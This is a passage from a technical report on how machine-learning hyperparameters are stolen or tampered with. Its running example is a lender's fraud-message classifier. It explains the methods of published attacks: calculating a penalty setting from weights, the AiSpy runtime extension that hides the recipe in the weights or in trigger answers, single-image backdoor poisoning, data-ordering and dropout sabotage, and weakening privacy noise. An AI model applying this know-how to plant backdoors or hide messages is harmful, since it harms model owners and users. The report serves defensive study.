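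No formula gives the best learning rate for a new model and dataset, so teams have to search, and the number of possible combinations of settings grows quickly. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long one such search would take. Thirteen learning rates, three optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights), four weight decays, four warm-up lengths and four batch sizes make 2,496 combinations. Testing all of them for 700 steps each would take 12 hours on two graphics processors for a model with 82 million weights, and 485 hours for Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights.

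This is the basis for Rahaman and colleagues' claim that a thief could save up to 20 days of GPU time. The figure is elapsed time on two processors, so the total is about 40 GPU-days. It also assumes an exhaustive search, which few teams would run. They also describe a shorter search that settles the learning rate first and then adjusts the rest, taking about 57,400 steps for a 7-billion-weight model. They estimate that this would take weeks of GPU time too, but at their measured speed of two seconds a step, it would take roughly 32 hours on one processor.

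A stolen recipe is useful only if it beats what the thief could find for free. In the same study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a set of Wikipedia articles with the best recipe lowered its perplexity from 24.6 to 11.0, while the comparison recipe raised it to 385.4. But the researchers had picked the comparison recipe at random from their list of plausible values, because they couldn't find a standard default for each case. A real competitor would start from published advice, such as *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, a free guide to fine-tuning models of 3 to 7 billion weights, written for small organisations that lack the resources to explore the settings themselves. The AiSpy experiments didn't measure the gap between a stolen recipe and the best public one. It is probably small for a company like the lender and larger for a developer whose every trial uses thousands of processors.

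Knowing a model's hyperparameters also helps with membership inference, a privacy attack meant to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. One method is to train shadow models that imitate the target, some with the record and some without it, and see which group the target resembles. This works best when the shadow models behave like the target. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker who knows the target's hyperparameters can reuse them. One who doesn't has more work to do, but can still search for the settings that make the shadow models most accurate, on the reasonable guess that the owner did the same.

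The criminal who wants fraud reports about Alder Supplies to go unread can use two entries in the lender's recipe, though not the learning rate. The weight of each message source shows which channel to use, and the payee cap shows how many messages to send.

### Calculating a setting from the weights

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed that a finished model can reveal one of its settings exactly. Their attack applies when training minimises a sum of this form:

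loss + λ × penalty

The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the hyperparameter λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. A large λ keeps the weights small, which stops the model from fitting noise in the data. The attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the finished weights, and wants to find λ.

At the lowest point of the sum, the slope is zero for every weight. The loss is pulling each weight one way and the penalty is pulling it back equally hard. The attacker can compute both slopes from the data and the weights, so λ is the only unknown left. If b is the list of the loss's slopes and a is the list of the penalty's slopes, then

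b + λa = 0

This is one equation for each weight, all with the same λ. A model with 529 weights gives 529 equations for a single number. They won't agree perfectly if training stopped slightly off the minimum, so the attacker takes the value that fits them best overall (the least-squares solution):

λ = −(a · b) / (a · a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

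A model with one weight is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the data are x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (2, 3, 5), and the model predicts y as w times x. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such a model, uses squared errors for the loss and the squared weight for the penalty:

(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + (5 − 3w)² + λw²

Half the slope of this sum is 14w − 23 + λw, where 14 is 1² + 2² + 3² and 23 is 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×5. Setting the slope to zero gives w = 23 / (14 + λ). An owner who trains with λ = 1 gets w = 23/15, or about 1.533.

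The thief runs the same equation the other way:

λ = (23 − 14w) / w

Substituting w = 23/15 gives λ = 1 exactly. If the owner rounds the weight to 1.5 before releasing it, the thief gets (23 − 21) / 1.5, or 1.33. A change of about 2% in the weight makes the estimate of λ a third too high. Wang and Gong prove that, in general, the attack returns the true value at an exact minimum, and that close to a minimum the error grows in proportion to the distance from it.

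### The tests, and the 16-cent model

Wang and Gong tried the attack on six public datasets, three for predicting quantities and three for classification, with between 100 and 45,210 records each. They used seven values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and trained regression models, support vector machines and small three-layer neural networks. The attack recovered λ accurately for every type of model. For the regression models, the error was below one part in 10,000. The estimates were most precise for ridge regression, because software can solve it exactly instead of approaching the minimum in steps.

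The attacker in this study is a customer of a cloud service, and has the training data because they uploaded it. The customer could let such a service search for λ, which took most of the computing time, or supply a value and pay only for the final training. Wang and Gong realised that a customer could pay for the search on a small sample, calculate the λ the service had found, and then train on the full dataset with that value.

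The researchers tested this on Amazon Machine Learning and used SigOpt, a separate tuning service, for the search. Amazon's service didn't disclose the weights of the models it trained, so they trained a model on 3% of the data, requested 200 predictions from it, used an existing technique to work out the weights from those predictions, and calculated λ from the weights. Then they trained on the full dataset.

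| Method | Cost | Difference in accuracy from the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Full search on all the data | $1.02 | – |
| Search on 3% of the data, steal λ, retrain on all of it | $0.16 | 0.92% |
| Search and train on 15% of the data | $0.15 | 5.1% |

A saving of 86 cents won't tempt many thieves, but in simulations it grew with the size of the dataset.

Rounding the weights was an inconsistent defence. Keeping one decimal place changed every model's performance by less than 2%. For ridge regression on one dataset, it made the error in λ about 100 billion times larger, though the original error was extremely close to zero. For LASSO, a similar method with a different penalty, the error on the same dataset grew only a hundredfold, and it stayed below about 0.1% on all the datasets. An attack on ridge regression divides by the weights, which are often small, and dividing by a small number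 magnifies any error. The LASSO penalty adds up the sizes of the weights instead of their squares, so its slope is always plus or minus one, and dividing by it doesn't magnify errors.

A thief also doesn't always need the exact value of λ, because a roughly correct one usually produces a good model. When the simulated service rounded its weights to one decimal, the customer could still use a 10% sample to train a classifier within about 0.1% of full accuracy, with a sixth of the computation.

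### Why the calculation fails on modern models

The equation holds only at the minimum of the training objective, and developers often stop training before they reach it. Suppose the owner of the one-weight model, with the true λ still equal to 1, starts from w = 0 and takes gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps before stopping | Weight | λ that the thief calculates |
|---|---|---|
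| 5 | 1.276 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 1.490 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 1.532 | 1.01 |

Stopping training early keeps the weight small, as a penalty does, so the thief can't tell which the owner used. If the owner used no penalty but stopped when the weight reached 1.533, before it got to the unpenalised best value of 1.643, the thief would infer that λ = 1. Developers of large language models typically stop well short of any minimum, because they pass through most of their data only once or a few times.

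The optimiser causes a different problem. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, and applies weight decay separately. If training settles, it settles where the rescaled gradient balances the decay. The rescaling depends on the history of the run, which the finished weights don't contain. Wang and Gong's proofs cover minima of the original sum of loss and regularisation penalty, not this kind of balance.

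Most hyperparameters don't appear in the equation. In the one-weight model, any learning rate small enough to converge leads to the same final weight, 23/15, so the rate can't be worked out from the final weight. Wang and Gong left learning rate, batch size, dropout and network architecture to future work. They also note that their attack fails if the attacker doesn't know the type of model, since two types with different settings can produce identical weights.

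Later researchers have mostly replaced the equation with pattern recognition. The attacker trains many models with known settings, records how each one behaves, and trains another program to guess the settings from the behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues report that Paul and Hei used this approach in 2026 on fine-tuned language models, inferring the model family, size, learning rate and batch size from the models' text alone. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) examines the same question for systems that learn by trial and error, where an outsider sees only the situations the systems face and the actions they take.

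Rahaman and colleagues describe the results of earlier work as approximate, indirect, limited to small models or dependent on what the victim publishes. They have a reason to stress this, since they claim their own attack recovers exact values, but the earlier approach does require the thief to train a collection of models, which is the work that stealing hyperparameters is meant to avoid. It makes sense if cheap imitations are good enough, or if the thief plans to use the same collection against many targets.

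The lender has little reason to worry about losing λ, its penalty setting, in this way. The original calculation requires the lender's 200,000 labelled messages, and anyone who has those has already taken something more valuable than λ.

### AiSpy: hiding the recipe inside the model

Rahaman and colleagues use malicious software called AiSpy to read the hyperparameters during training, so they don't need to infer them. AiSpy is an extension to the runtime, the software that carries out a model's computations on the hardware. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers, partly because no single supplier can support every kind of chip. For speed, extensions get direct access to numbers in memory, which can include weights and gradients, and AiSpy abuses this access. It would reach the victim through a compromised or imitation package, as LiteLLM's malware did.

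AiSpy then hides the settings in the model, so the owner releases them along with the model. It doesn't send them out over the network, as an ordinary thief would, because companies monitor network traffic and a single alarm would expose AiSpy.

The message is only 14 bits long. The extension and the thief share a list of plausible values for each of five settings, so the extension only has to record a position on each list. The learning rate takes six bits, and the optimiser, weight decay, warm-up and batch size take two bits each.

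If the owner publishes the weights, the extension spreads each bit across 1,024 of them, raising or lowering each one slightly in a secret pattern. The changes are far too small to affect the model's behaviour, and they look like noise to anyone without the pattern. The thief uses the pattern to add up the same weights and can tell from the total whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. Later fine-tuning also alters the weights, but its effects mostly cancel out when so many are added together.

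If the owner offers only an API, the extension adds examples at the end of training that teach the model to answer a few unusual questions with particular everyday words, each of which stands for a hyperparameter value. The thief asks these questions after the model goes on sale. They are too specific for normal users to ask by accident.

The main experiments covered 19 of the 20 possible combinations of five language models, from 82 million to 7 billion weights, and four text datasets. The researchers ran each combination three times. They recovered all 14 bits from the weights in all 57 runs, and the hidden message never changed the model's perplexity by more than 0.0024. Nine questions were enough to recover the full recipe from the model's answers in every configuration.

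These results are strong evidence that a small message can survive inside a model, but weaker evidence that an extension can read someone else's recipe. Rahaman and colleagues found the recipes with their own search before embedding them, and they ran most of the tests as ordinary scripts. They then built AiSpy into ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source runtime, and got matching results, but for the weights route they report this only for DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. An extension's access also varies a good deal, and is widest in ONNX Runtime's training software and narrower in PyTorch. An extension to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

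The attack works only if someone installs the extension and the thief has agreed on the secret with its author beforehand. Someone who downloads the model without the secret learns nothing from it. AiSpy is an odd choice for most criminals, since software in that position could also steal passwords or customer data. It suits a patient attacker whose target trains on isolated machines, because the target can block every network connection from its training system but must eventually let the model leave it.

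The lender never publishes its weights, and its API returns only one of two categories, so neither route would work as tested. In principle, each answer could still reveal one bit, so an outsider with a customer account would need 14 carefully chosen messages. The experiments covered only models that write text.

### Detecting and removing the hidden recipe

Five malware scanners raised no useful alarm about AiSpy. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this is because public rule sets contain no rules for this kind of program. A scanner that searches language models for backdoors classed all the altered models as benign. A detector that used timing and summaries of the model's internal signals did no better than guessing.

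How hard the message is to remove depends on where it is stored. The copy in the weights survived further fine-tuning and the deletion of up to half the weights. The question-and-answer version stayed intact through five passes of clean fine-tuning but had begun to fade by ten. Fine-tuning doesn't help an owner whose runtime is still compromised, because the extension can put the message back at the end. The final fine-tuning would have to take place on separate machines with separately sourced software.

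Rahaman and colleagues also suggest switching off unused extension features, limiting what each extension may read and change, and repeating a sample of training steps on independent software to compare the results. The comparison would have to allow for harmless rounding differences without hiding an attack, and they leave that problem open. The lender's package lock keeps out unreviewed extensions, but it can't limit what an approved extension does once training starts.

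### One poisoned picture

AiSpy's second main result is a poisoning attack in which an accomplice adds a single picture to the training set. The picture has a visible trigger, the wrong label and a pattern too faint for people to see. The extension detects the pattern, removes it, and then repeatedly feeds the picture back into training, strengthening its effect on the weights each time. By default, the combined amplification is a thousandfold. The file on disk doesn't change, so the signed manifest still matches.

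Rahaman and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of trigger and three standard datasets. One poisoned picture made the backdoor work 0.1% to 3.2% of the time without the extension, and 92.0% to 97.7% of the time with it. Their summary gives "over 97%" for all three datasets, but only the easiest one reached that. Two filters detected most of the poison when it made up 2.5% of the data, but missed it when there was only one poisoned picture.

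The criminal's 12 messages about Alder Supplies required an accomplice with access to the configuration file. An extension like this could replace the accomplice without changing the configuration. But the published attack adds faint noise to a picture, and a typed message has no obvious place for it. The researchers expect the method to extend to sound and other inputs made of continuous numbers, but they tested only images.

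They also tried several attacks that need no accomplice. In one, the extension adds noise to the gradients late in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The owner pays for a full training run, gets a slightly worse model and will probably blame the hyperparameters. Another attack leaves the model clean and changes its answers as it runs. This would get past both the lender's name-swap test and its signed release, because the test runs on separate software and the signature doesn't cover the runtime on the serving machines. The lender should add that runtime to what the release gate signs.

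### Trackers, logs and repositories

Most outsiders won't need these methods if they can find the hyperparameters written down. Machine learning teams commonly use an experiment tracker, a website that stores the settings and scores of every run. A tracker is more useful to a thief than the final configuration file because it also shows which settings failed. A thief who wants to train a slightly different model can use both the successful and the failed settings.

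A single stolen password may be enough to open an experiment tracker. The LiteLLM malware stole the sort of credentials that protect trackers and the storage behind them. The agent that broke into Hugging Face reached customer datasets, and an intruder like that could also read any configuration files a customer keeps beside the data. Either kind of access would be enough to steal a training recipe, though neither incident is a confirmed case of such theft. These thefts would be hard to count, since copying a page of settings leaves little trace and the victim has less reason to announce it than a leak of customer data.

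Teams also reveal hyperparameters by accident. Training programs often print the whole configuration at the top of the log, so an engineer who posts a log on a public forum to ask about an error also posts the settings. Some programs save the settings in a file next to the weights, and uploading the entire folder publishes that file too. A configuration deleted from a code repository remains in the history, where anyone with access can look it up. Earlier research that Rahaman and colleagues cite found that hyperparameters can also leak through plots in scientific papers, such as training loss curves.

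### Suppliers and departing staff

Some suppliers see the settings because customers pay them to choose them. In the Amazon experiment, SigOpt chose λ, so it knew the value before anyone calculated it. A cloud provider's administrators may be able to read the storage that holds a client's configuration, and a consultant who tunes one company's model takes that experience to the next client.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) shows that the provider of an open model can plant a backdoor that later makes a customer's fine-tuned version reveal its training data. The provider only needs to be able to send questions to the customer's model. Across four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the fine-tuning data in practical settings. The attack steals data rather than hyperparameters, but Wang and Gong's calculation requires the training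 data, which an outsider usually lacks.

Leaks through employees are the hardest to prevent because there is so little information to take. An engineer who wants to take the lender's dataset to a new job has to copy 200,000 messages, and software that watches for large transfers may detect this. The five settings in the AiSpy experiments fit into 14 bits. Anyone who has worked with them for a month knows them by heart and may not think of them as confidential.

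On the engineer's last day, the lender can close the engineer's accounts and change the settings that would help a criminal, which are the payee cap and the weights it gives to each source of messages. It can't usefully change a learning rate that works.

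## What can an attacker achieve by changing hyperparameters?

An attacker who can change the lender's training recipe can do more harm than one who can only read and copy it. The change may make training fail, so the lender pays for the computing and gets no usable model. It may also produce a model that is slightly worse than it should be. Or the model may score as well as before, perhaps better, but lose a safety or privacy property that the score doesn't measure.

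The possible harm depends on what the attacker can edit. The configuration file holds values such as the dropout rate and the random seed. The training software uses those values to make millions of random choices, such as which message comes next and which neurons (the network's computing units) to switch off. Researchers have mostly studied attackers who control the random choices and leave the configuration values alone. Controlling the choices usually requires access to the training software, which the criminal's accomplice doesn't have.

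### From 0.19 to 0.21

A small change to the learning rate can be enough to make training fail. Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is 5w², so the best value is 0 and the slope is 10w. The curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weight moves, is 10 everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

w_new = w − η × 10w = (1 − 10η) × w

so every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 10η.

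| Learning rate η | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of the error after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00019 | 0.9981 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 |

Gradient descent diverges here if the learning rate is above 0.2, which is 2 divided by the curvature. At 0.19, each step overshoots zero but leaves the weight a tenth closer to it. At 0.21, each step leaves the weight a tenth farther away, so over 50 steps the error grows about 117-fold and the loss, which depends on the square of the error, grows almost 14,000-fold.

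A reviewer who sees the learning rate change from 0.19 to 0.21 can't tell that the change breaks training, because the configuration file doesn't contain the curvature of the loss. In a real network, the curvature differs by direction and changes during training, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. Optimisers such as AdamW change this limit by rescaling the steps.

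The lender's engineers would soon notice if the training loss shot up, and they would stop the run. An attacker who wants to waste more of their money could instead edit the learning-rate schedule so that the rate jumps when the run is 90% complete. The cost then depends on how recently the job saved a checkpoint.

A learning rate that is far too low looks less suspicious, because the loss still falls smoothly. At 0.00019, the example needs about 2,400 steps to remove 99% of the error, compared with 44 at 0.19. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) tested a similar change in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 in small networks that assessed credit applications or recognised handwritten digits. Training took longer and reached lower accuracy. An extreme dropout setting had the same effects. These were side experiments in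 an appendix, but they are unusual in this research because the attacker only has to edit an ordinary setting.

### Initial weights and seeds

The paper's main experiments involved tampering with a network's initial weights. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron whose result before ReLU is negative for every training example always outputs zero, and training can't correct it because no gradient passes through it.

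Initial weights are normally random, with about as many negative values as positive ones. The attack rearranges these weights without changing their values, so their average and spread stay the same. In one layer, it gathers the most negative weights in certain neurons, which then output zero. In the next layer, it puts the large positive weights on connections from those dead neurons and the negative weights on connections from the live ones, so very little signal gets through. The attacker needs no training data to do this.

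One version of the attack leaves a chosen number of neurons working. On handwritten digits, it limited networks that normally exceed 98% accuracy to about 50%. On pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly over 50%, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it fell from 65% to about 50%. A cruder version was hard to control, because the fully connected networks either learned nothing or eventually recovered fully.

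Anyone working on these well-known datasets would notice such a loss. A team with a new dataset doesn't know what accuracy to expect and might blame the data. Grosse and colleagues read the answers to 115 questions posted on two programming forums about failing networks, to see whether the advice would help a victim discover the attack. Most answers suggested a bug, a problem with the data or a change to the model. Only four could have exposed the attack, and three of those were about networks with more obvious symptoms.

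The accomplice couldn't get this result by changing the seed in the configuration file. Even in a tiny layer of 100 weights, the chance that the 50 smallest all land in one chosen half is about 1 in 10^29, and a 64-bit seed allows only about 2 × 10^19 starting points. An attacker could still try many seeds and keep the worst. If accuracy across untampered runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the worst of 1,000 seeds would lower accuracy by about one point, and finding it would take 1,000 training runs. The loss would be hard to spot, though, because accuracy in these experiments could differ by up to 2% even between runs with the same seed.

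### The order of the data

Gradient descent relies on each batch being a random sample of the data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out that training systems rarely test or enforce this. Their attacker controls only the software or storage that feeds data to the training job, such as the operating system, the disk or the program that picks the batches.

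The attacker doesn't need to see the model. During the first epoch (one complete pass through the data), the attack code lets the batches through and trains a small stand-in model on them. After that, the code ranks the examples by how badly the stand-in handles them and supplies them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest.

Regrouping the examples into new batches did the most damage. A CIFAR-10 classifier normally reached 90.5% accuracy, but under this attack its best accuracy was 26% to 31%, in the first epoch, before the reordering started. In almost every later epoch, its accuracy was no better than chance. The accuracy of a news article classifier fell from 90.9% to between 56.5% and 89.2%, depending on the order.

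Reordering the batches without changing their contents lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10, by 22 to 24 on the harder CIFAR-100, and by almost nothing on the news articles. But these tests kept reusing the batches from the first epoch. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches every epoch and then reordered them, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from repeating the same batches.

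An attacker who can choose which examples go into a batch can also plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures. The attack code calculates the gradient that a set of poisoned pictures would produce, tries random selections of real pictures, and supplies the selection whose gradient is closest. When the attacker had access to the model and used a trigger that covered the whole picture, the model gave the attacker's label to 91% of pictures with the trigger, compared with 11% after normal training. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Without access to the model the figure was 56%, and with a trigger of nine white lines it was 18%.

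Newer experiments suggest that order alone has a smaller effect when the attacker can't interfere throughout training. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose the first 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to push neurons towards permanently outputting zero, then trained on the rest as usual. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. The attacker needed full access to the model and data, and choosing the 100 digits by the published method takes roughly 25 million trial updates. Each result comes from a single run, and placing 50 digits first did less harm than placing 20, so part of the difference may be chance. Adding 200 specially made digits to a shuffled dataset, which is data poisoning rather than reordering, did much more harm, usually cutting accuracy to 86–88%.

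The best evidence for a larger model comes from fine-tuning experiments on the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor worked best when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through the run. When all the poison came at the start, later training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero, whereas mixing a similar number of clean examples in with the poison hardly weakened the attack. Someone who controls only the order of the training data could therefore help another attacker's poison survive.

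The lender's configuration file probably has one setting that affects the order of training examples, a switch for shuffling. The worst order that Shumailov and colleagues tried filled each batch with examples from a single category. If the lender stores all its urgent messages before its routine ones, the accomplice could get much the same result by turning shuffling off.

### Choosing which neurons to drop

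In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) studied an attacker who keeps the dropout rate unchanged but chooses which neurons to drop, instead of letting the software pick them at random. A program that checks the dropout step still finds the expected share of zeros and correct values everywhere else.

Their simplest attack drops the most active neurons every time. At a dropout rate of 0.5, it reduced image classifiers' accuracy from 97.4% to 12.1% on handwritten digits and from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, which is little or no better than guessing. The models recovered quickly when the dropout rate was low enough. The attack requires malicious dropout code, which could come from a compromised package, but it doesn't require access to the labels.

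An attacker who has the labels can target one category by dropping the signals from all its examples, so that the model almost never predicts it. On CIFAR-100 this lowered overall accuracy only from 60.9% to 59.7%, because each category is 1% of the data.

This attack would suit the criminal. If one in ten of the lender's messages is urgent, a model that marks everything as routine is 90% accurate. It would also pass the name-swap test, because it marks every message as routine whatever the company name. To detect the problem, the lender would have to measure separately how many of the urgent messages the model marks as urgent.

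A subtler attack reserves a tenth of the neurons and trains them on only a few examples of one category, which biases them towards it. On CIFAR-100, the share of "apple" predictions that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above normal. However, the 47.1% comes from the best of five attacked runs, whereas the 81.7% is an average of normal runs. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker can train several times and keep the best result. A dishonest cloud provider can do this, but an attacker who hides code in a software package has to accept the result of whatever run the victim makes.

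The attacks need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Possible by editing the configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful learning rate | One value | Very little | Yes |
| Rearranged initial weights (Grosse and colleagues) | The code that sets them | The network's structure | No |
| Harmful batches (Shumailov and colleagues) | Whatever feeds data to the job | Nothing in advance, though seeing the model helps with a backdoor | Only crudely, by turning shuffling off |
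| First 100 examples (Li and colleagues) | The order of the dataset | The model, its starting weights and the data | Only if the attacker can also reorder the dataset |
| Selective dropout (Yuan and colleagues) | The dropout code | The labels, to target a chosen category | No, only the rate |

The studies of initial weights, batches and dropout tested small networks, mostly on images, so their percentages are a poor guide to what would happen to the lender's language model. AiSpy's attack on gradients, described in the previous section, is a more recent way to make a model slightly worse without changing its settings.

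### Less noise and better scores

Privacy noise is the clearest case of a setting that an attacker can weaken without lowering accuracy. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) gives the usual definition of this protection, called differential privacy. If two training datasets differ by a single record, the probability of any result may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A lower ε means the finished model reveals less about whether a particular customer's message was in the data.

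The setting σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured as a multiple of the cap on each message's gradient. Rényi accounting, a common way to add up the privacy loss over many steps, gives this limit when each of T steps uses the whole dataset:

privacy loss = α × T / (2σ²)

Here α, a number above 1, sets how much weight the calculation gives to rare but revealing results. Since σ is squared, halving it quadruples the loss. If the program uses small random batches instead, the calculation is more complicated, and the loss can rise even faster when there is little noise.

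Privacy statements usually quote ε. Suppose the lender trains for 100 full-dataset steps with σ = 20 and sets δ to one in a million. The standard conversion gives an ε of about 2.8. If the accomplice changes σ to 10, ε rises to about 5.8. Because ε is an exponent, this raises the limit on how much one message can change the odds from about 16-fold to over 300-fold. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker might learn much less.

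Lower noise makes each step more accurate, so the model's test scores tend to improve. The model would pass the release gate, and the data scientists might be pleased with it. An automated search based only on accuracy would also tend to lower σ, even without an attacker.

If the accomplice lowers σ in the file, the program will probably calculate and log the higher ε, which anyone reading the log can see. A malicious package that halves the noise as the program adds it is harder to detect, because the file still shows a σ of 20 and the log still shows an ε of 2.8.

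An attacker who can predict the noise doesn't have to reduce it. The noise comes from a random number generator, and anyone who knows the generator's algorithm and seed can reproduce it. An attacker who also sees the noisy gradients can subtract the noise and try to reconstruct the training data. Prabhu and colleagues examined popular machine learning frameworks and found seeds based on fixed text or the system clock, as well as privacy noise from generators that aren't cryptographically secure. A seed based on the time in whole seconds has only 86,400 possible values in a day, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The final model doesn't contain the separate noisy gradients, so this attack is mainly a danger when training is spread across several organisations or when an attacker can observe it.

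Lowering the drift penalty in reinforcement learning could cause a similar failure. A lower penalty lets a model move farther from its original behaviour in search of a higher score, and the score won't show whether the model has also become less cautious. This is an inference from how the penalty works, not the result of a measured attack.

### Settings that make poisoning easier

Hyperparameters also affect how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) aimed to help engineers choose settings that resist backdoors. They gradually increased the amount of poison in the training data and noted the point at which the backdoor's success was halfway between its lowest and highest levels. Their trigger, a pattern covering 5% of each input, was deliberately easy to learn. They then searched for hyperparameters that raised the amount of poison needed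 to reach that point while keeping most of the model's accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary recipe | Accuracy, resistant recipe | Poisoned examples needed, ordinary recipe | Poisoned examples needed, resistant recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.7% | 90.5% | 21 | 72 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 92.8% | 91.4% | 50 | 197 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 86.5% | 3 | 16 |
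| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 57.9% | 54.6% | 51 | 128 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 70.2% | 68.9% | 10 | 39 |

More realistic triggers needed more poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a single dot needed about 97 poisoned images with the ordinary training recipe and 294 with the resistant one. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

Extra resistance can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, making the model about nine times as resistant lowered accuracy by 15 points, and making it about 100 times as resistant lowered it by 42. Models trained with the resistant settings also did worse on a category with few examples, probably because those settings limit how much a model learns from any small group. The lender's model might therefore miss a rare kind of genuine fraud.

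Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that nobody had compromised the training system, so they didn't test an attacker who edits the recipe. But their results suggest that if a team had adopted the resistant recipe for CIFAR-10, an attacker who restored the ordinary one would need 3 poisoned pictures instead of 16, and accuracy would rise by 2.8 points. An attacker who searched for the least resistant recipe might need even fewer pictures.

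The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found may therefore still depend on the training recipe. The protection the lender gets from its payee cap may depend on it too. Even if the lender's tests show that 20 messages are too few to teach the model anything about a company, that result holds only for the recipe it used. An accomplice who changes the recipe might make 20 messages enough without changing the cap.

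### ByteDance, 2024

The best-known allegation of sabotage during training involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training task. In an internal notice in November, the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's training, because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources.

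ByteDance disputed other parts of the story. It said that the claims of more than 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing. According to a company insider quoted by Yicai, a Chinese news outlet, he blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the Haidian District Court had accepted the case by late November. The headline presents the sabotage as fact, but the case was still pending, so this coverage can't establish who was right.

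*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes the anonymous posts that made more detailed claims about the method. Some said that the intern had injected code and altered "parameters" on a group of machines, causing up to $10 million in damage. Others said he had sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance's published allegation mentions code but not hyperparameters, and "parameters" in a translated post could mean the settings, the weights or something else.

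The amount claimed in the lawsuit is probably a better estimate of the cost than the rumoured $10 million. Legal experts cited by TechNode, a technology news site, thought it matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing. If they are right, the damage was about a ninth of the rumoured figure.

### Evidence outside laboratories

There is very little evidence that anyone has tampered with hyperparameters in a real attack. The ByteDance case suggests that an insider might have the motive and access to disrupt training, but the accused denied it and the reported allegation doesn't identify any changed setting. Yuan and colleagues mention a start-up that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019 for allegedly degrading its model's performance, but this is also an accusation, and it's unclear whether it involves training. More generally, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were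 no publicly known backdoor attacks on models in commercial use.

Successful tampering would be hard to recognise, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Engineers often choose bad learning rates by accident, and a model that is one point less accurate rarely prompts an investigation. Lowering the privacy noise may cause no visible problem at all. Because accidental bad settings are common, most suspicious settings are probably honest mistakes, and the lender shouldn't assume sabotage.

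Hyperparameters need protecting mainly because tampering with them takes so little effort. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can raise the learning rate or lower the privacy noise, and the effects follow from the mathematics. The more elaborate attacks on data order, initial weights and dropout usually require control of the training software or storage. An attacker with that access could often steal passwords or replace the finished model instead, so the lender has more reason to worry about an unnoticed edit to its configuration file than about these elaborate attacks.

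## How are hyperparameters protected in practice?

The lender's configuration file sets the learning rate to 0.00002. People and software can replace that value at several points before it reaches the optimiser, and training uses whichever value arrives.

### From the file to the optimiser

The file sits in a code repository, where anyone with the right permission can edit it. OpenSSF describes an insider attack much like the accomplice's. In its example, a configuration file specifies an equal mix of two data sources, and an insider changes the split to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable one. Both sources have already passed their checks, so standard validation may find nothing wrong.

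The lender's learning rate may also have come from an experiment tracker, because some teams use a script to copy the best trial's settings into the next run. If the lender does this, anyone who can edit the tracker's records can set that rate.

Training programs commonly let the command that launches a job override the configuration file, and some also read environment variables, which are named values stored on the machine. An extra option in the command could raise the learning rate to 0.0002, ten times the approved value, while the file in the repository still shows 0.00002.

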